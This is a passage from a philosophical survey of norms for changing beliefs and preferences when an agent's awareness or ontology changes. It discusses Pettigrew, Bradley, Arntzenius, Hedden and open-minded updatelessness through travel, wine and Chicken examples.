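The pump therefore works against an agent that foresees its own reversal and ignores it. But an ontology change usually comes as a surprise. A traveller who buys a bus ticket can't allow for the later discovery that drivers abandon buses, because anyone who considers a particular new possibility is already aware of it, as Pettigrew explains in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*. Nobody who knew only what the traveller knew then could plan the trades.

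Someone who knew more than the traveller could plan these trades. A clerk at the bus company might sell the traveller a ticket, mention the abandoned buses, and then charge for a refund. But the clerk could do the same with ordinary news, by selling the ticket before revealing that traffic is heavy. In both cases the traveller loses money to someone better informed, which doesn't show that the traveller's preferences are incoherent.

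Even a foreseeable reversal may not be a reason to keep one's old preferences. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, accepts that people whose preferences change can be exploited by anyone who anticipates the change, but denies that this makes it rational to keep a preference just to avoid exploitation.

### Sure-loss arguments when awareness grows

Pettigrew takes six arguments for ordinary conditionalisation and works out what each implies for an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility without learning any new fact. Three of the arguments are based on practical benefits and three on the accuracy of beliefs. Although all six support the same rule for learning a fact, they support three different norms for growing awareness, which he calls Anything Goes, the Weak Reflection Principle and Conservatism.

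Anything Goes comes from arguments that rate an agent's plans for updating by their expected utility. To calculate expected utility, the agent would need a probability for each way its awareness might grow, and it can't have one. If we did the calculation for the agent, using a probability function that extends its old one, the best plan would be to keep every old probability. Pettigrew objects that this assumes what is in dispute, that the agent should keep judging by its old probabilities.

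The Weak Reflection Principle comes from a sure-loss argument. An agent accepts some bets now and others after its awareness grows, and together these can lose money however things turn out. To rule this out, its present probabilities must be a weighted average of those its plan might lead it to adopt. Suppose someone thinks their friend Jan is equally likely to be on the political left or right. If they come to distinguish socialists from communists, they will raise the probability that she is on the right to 7/12. If they instead come to distinguish two kinds of conservative, they will lower it to 5/12. Neither change makes sense, but the two average 1/2, so the plan is safe from sure loss. Whatever change actually occurs, we can always invent another possible change that would have balanced it. The principle therefore restricts what an agent plans to believe, but not what it ends up believing.

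It is also unclear what a plan for an unimagined possibility could be. Pettigrew suggests treating it as either a disposition or a way to judge a change afterwards. But a disposition may exist without being reasonable. Bradley imagines someone who has never heard of quetzals but is disposed to accept even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q". This disposition gives them no reason to think there is an even chance that quetzals can fly.

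Conservatism comes from arguments that use the old probabilities to evaluate the new ones directly. If the agent has only divided an old possibility, its old probabilities come out best by this test, so it should keep them. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict, because someone who spread their confidence evenly over three possibilities might reasonably spread it evenly over four. If the new possibility lies outside all the old ones, the old probabilities no longer cover every case, so the argument doesn't constrain the new probabilities.

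A weaker betting argument does show that the old probabilities have to change. Suppose the traveller has just realised that the driver might abandon the bus, but still gives heavy and light traffic a probability of 0.5 each. The traveller would pay £1 for a bet that returns £2 in heavy traffic, and £1 for a bet that returns £2 in light traffic. Together the bets break even in either kind of traffic and lose £2 if the driver abandons the bus. Pettigrew, who uses a similar example, regards the possibility of loss without any possibility of gain as a reason to replace the old probabilities, but the argument doesn't determine what the new ones should be.

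Pettigrew thinks that an agent's old probabilities have authority only while the agent still sees the world through them. They tend to lose that authority when the agent realises that it would have started from different probabilities if it had thought of the new possibility earlier. Usually this affects only some of the probabilities. For example, a new political category may unsettle someone's opinions about a particular person but not their opinions about how many white rhinos are left. Pettigrew thinks no norm governs when old probabilities lose their authority.

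One could object that changing one's mind without evidence guarantees a loss of accuracy. Suppose someone gives the same prediction of rain a probability of 0.4 today and 0.6 tomorrow. The squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains, whereas holding 0.5 on both days would have given a total of 0.50. Pettigrew replies that on the second day it is too late to choose 0.5 for both. The same reply applies to the money pump, because an agent that holds A and now prefers B can't get its first payment back by refusing the second trade.

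### Conditional preferences that stay fixed

These arguments concern beliefs. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) gives the most detailed account of legitimate change in preferences, and considers changes that come from changes of belief. Suppose a guest prefers to bring white wine if the host is serving fish and red if the host is serving meat. When the guest learns that it will be fish, the preference between the wines may change, but the two conditional preferences should stay fixed, as a stable weighing relation does while the active preferences vary.

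Let v be the agent's old desirabilities and q its new probabilities, and let the Aᵢ be the possibilities whose probabilities have shifted. On Bradley's rule, the new desirability of X is

Σ v(X and Aᵢ) · q(Aᵢ given X) − k,

where k is the same for every X and so doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose a traffic report raises the probability of heavy traffic from 0.5 to 0.8, however the traveller decides to travel. Leaving out k, the bus now scores (0.8 × −2) + (0.2 × 1) = −1.4, and walking still scores −1. The traveller switches to walking but would still prefer the bus in light traffic.

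This formula assumes that the conditional preferences stay fixed and that the desirabilities of the Aᵢ all shift by the same amount, k. Bradley thinks the second assumption is the simplest and most natural one. He proves that if the first assumption holds, and the agent's preferences also satisfy Jeffrey's axioms and have no upper or lower bound, a more general rule can represent the change, but that rule leaves the new desirabilities of the Aᵢ open. To prefer white to red given fish is just to prefer "white and fish" to "red and fish", so the test needs only preferences and is available on the representational reading. If the traveller began to prefer the bus even in heavy traffic, the report about traffic could not be the whole explanation. There are exceptions, because the way someone learns a fact can affect them too. For example, a person who discovers a snake in the house by standing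 on it may change their mind about other things besides where the snake is.

The rule applies clearly to the caloric agent, which had always allowed a 10% chance that caloric didn't exist. If it preferred a warm vessel to a cold one on that supposition, then paying for cold after the discovery is a change of values, not just a response to news. But a traveller who had never thought of abandoned buses had no preference conditional on one, and the theorem assumes the same set of propositions before and after. We could still require the traveller to go on preferring the bus in light traffic. That requirement is compatible with a utility of −2 for being stranded, which favours the bus, and with −4, which favours walking. It also assumes that we can separate old commitments from new ones, which Steele and Stefánsson doubt.

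In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff criticises the model for ignoring similarities between options and gaps in the agent's ranking. Both omissions matter after an ontology change, because the ranking then has many gaps and similarity to an old option may be the best guide to a new option's value.

### Expected desires and averaged selves

Arntzenius proposes a norm for agents that can foresee changes in their preferences. His principle of desire reflection requires the desirability of X now to equal the desirability the agent expects it to have later:

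Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)].

The principle allows for changes of taste. Someone who likes bananas best today and knows they will like oranges best tomorrow satisfies it if they already want an orange for tomorrow's lunch. They violate it if they want a banana for that lunch, knowing that in the morning they will wish they had ordered an orange.

In the paper he relies only on a weaker version, under which updating on evidence should not by itself produce a violation. He compares one's future self to a friend who started with the same beliefs and utilities, has since learned more, and may give advice but not reasons. Taking the friend's advice would be sensible. The comparison is less convincing for an ontology change, because a friend with a new ontology also needs utilities for outcomes that the original utilities didn't cover.

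The principle can at least rule out a predictable drift in the value of an old option. The traveller values the bus at −0.5. If being stranded turns out to have a probability of 0.2 and a utility of −4, the value of the bus falls to −1.2. The principle allows this fall if the traveller had thought it equally likely that some unforeseen consideration would raise the value to 0.2, since the two values average −0.5. London and Mohseni's reflection principle for refined options is equally permissive about any single outcome. Neither principle applies to the utility of being stranded, because the traveller had no earlier value for it.

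An agent can violate the principle without any change in what it wants. Arntzenius argues that Jeffrey's theory itself produces violations. Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1, and a predictor who is 90% reliable has put $10 in A only if he expected her to take A alone. On Jeffrey's theory, taking A alone scores 9 and taking both scores 2. Yet Mary knows that after she has seen the contents, taking both will score 1 more than taking A alone, whatever she sees, even though her utilities stay the same. The blog post *Desire Reflection* disputes this, arguing that agents who satisfy the corresponding principle for beliefs also satisfy this one.

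The principle also compares numbers across times. Arntzenius notes that if desirabilities only represent an agent's preferences at a time, there may be no fact about whether a desirability has stayed the same. He therefore requires only that some permissible choice of scales satisfy the equation. Suppose the customer now prefers coffee to juice by 1 unit, but is 90% sure of preferring juice by 1 unit tomorrow and 10% sure of still preferring coffee by 1 unit. The expected difference is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 rather than 1, which violates the principle. But if each possible future ranking can have its own scale, we may count the future preference for coffee as 19 units, and the expected difference becomes 1.9 − 0.9 = 1. A realist who takes strength of desire to be a real quantity can reject the 19 as false. On the representational reading, 19 is as acceptable as 1, so in a choice between two drinks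 the principle excludes only reversals that the customer is certain of.

The proposal in *Choosing for Changing Selves* also requires a common scale. Pettigrew accepts that values change and recommends choosing by a weighted average of the utilities of one's past, present and future selves. The machine in the corridor wanted to be at the right end and, after a faulty update, wants to be at the left end. If each self gives 1 to its favourite end and 0 to the other, and both have equal weight, the ends tie. Doubling the old utilities changes only their scale, but it makes the right end win. The old self also has no utility for the newly discovered middle location to put into the average. The proposal can therefore preserve some influence for an old goal, but only over options that the old self could evaluate.

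### The time-slice view

Some philosophers think the search for diachronic norms is a mistake. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that the attitudes an agent ought to have at a time don't depend directly on its attitudes at other times, and that its beliefs about its own past or future attitudes play the same role as its beliefs about other people's. Sarah Moss has defended a similar view.

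Hedden's main argument uses puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a teletransporter destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about which duplicate, if either, is the original person. But we can know what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe without settling that, just by knowing what evidence she has. If conditionalisation were a basic norm, what she ought to believe would depend on whether the New York traveller's old beliefs were hers.

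The obvious objection is that people who keep changing their minds seem irrational. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without any new evidence. He replies that we can criticise Frank without a norm that links different times. Frank has the same evidence at breakfast and at lunch, so the same belief is right at both times.

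This reply assumes that evidence determines what one ought to believe. For preferences, we would need a similar standard for what one ought to want. *Replacing Diachronic Principles* (2015), a chapter of Hedden's later book, looks for a replacement for "utility conditionalization" and considers both Humean views of desire and the view that desires are a kind of belief. If reasons make some basic wants correct, a time-slice theorist can use those reasons to criticise the machine that now prefers the left end. Otherwise, the theorist cannot criticise the machine as long as its present ranking is coherent. Its owner, who wanted a machine that goes to the right end, can still complain, but that complaint is not a charge of irrationality.

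### Open-minded updatelessness

A commitment may also tie an agent to its earlier standpoint. An "updateless" agent chooses the policy that looks best from some initial standpoint and keeps to it even when later information would favour a different act. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses the time-slice view to question whether rationality requires any such commitment. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider what an updateless agent should do if it discovers a possibility that would have changed its commitment.

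Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two players approach each other and each must dare or swerve. Alice plays an opponent who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. She commits to daring whatever he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. He dares anyway, and it occurs to her that he may be a "crazy" predictor, who dares whatever her policy is.

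| Alice's policy when he dares | Result with a normal predictor | Result with a crazy predictor | Expected utility if the probability of "crazy" is p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare anyway | 0, because he foresees it and swerves | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1, because he foresees it and dares | −1 | −1 |

A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and crashes. An open-minded agent works out what prior probabilities it should have had, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that was best by those probabilities, among those that fit what it has already done. Alice doesn't update on having seen him dare, so this isn't conditionalisation. If the revised prior for a crazy predictor is above 1/10, she swerves. With a prior of 1/2, for instance, daring scores −5.

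A normal predictor can take advantage of this. He foresees that if he dares, Alice will think of the crazy type and swerve, so he dares, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also describe a variant that returns to its old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable, but that variant crashes into crazy predictors. They show that no agent can always be both unexploitable and optimal by its revised prior, and they prefer to give up unexploitability. Like Bradley, they treat exploitation as a drawback, not as proof of irrationality. That seems right here, since Alice can avoid exploitation only by accepting what she now considers a larger expected loss.

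Alice's discovery adds a new kind of opponent but no new outcome, so she can re-evaluate her plan with her old utilities. A temperature agent that had committed itself to keeping a region at 20 degrees would first need utilities for quantum states. Macé and colleagues take the revised prior as given and leave open whether an agent should also be open-minded about its values, which they connect with ontological crises. The temperature agent may not be able to stay closed-minded either. Macé and colleagues note that an old plan gives no guidance if it requires an action that turns out to be impossible, and a plan stated in terms of atoms may fail in the same way if the new model has no atoms.

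### A change of values or a new description

Suppose an agent that used to rank vessels by warmth now ranks them by the average energy of their particles. If every old comparison gives the same result, the representational reading implies that the agent has the same preferences under a new description. To check this, we have to say which options in the new ontology correspond to the old ones.

Whether the faulty machine's preference has reversed depends on how we match the two corridors. If we match them by what the machine senses at each end, it has reversed. If we match the old right end with the new left end, all the machine's old preferences between locations survive, and it has merely redescribed them. On the representational reading, we can therefore tell a change of values from a redescription only relative to a matching, and we can't choose the matching by how well it preserves the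 preferences we are testing. We could instead base the matching on sensor readings or a theory that relates the two models. A realist also needs a matching to say what a stored state is now about, but can check whether the same inner state still drives the machine.

Bradley now accepts Roussos's point that the matching has to come before the ratio rule, but adds that we still need to explain what justifies matching one way rather than another.

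In some cases, an agent gains a preference without reversing or redescribing an old one. Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* that if an agent's ranking may have gaps, gaining a preference where there was none counts as a change. By that standard, the traveller's preferences change as soon as the traveller forms an opinion about being stranded, even if every old preference remains the same.

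None of these norms determines that opinion. The traveller could arrive at a utility of −2 or −4 after a surprise they had no means of planning for, and neither value disturbs their existing conditional preferences. Averaging over selves gives a definite answer only once someone supplies the weights, scales and missing utilities. This fits Bradley's view that rationality requires only consistency. Anyone who claims that the traveller now values being stranded at −4 needs evidence about the traveller, such as how much they dislike waiting or which gambles they would have refused.
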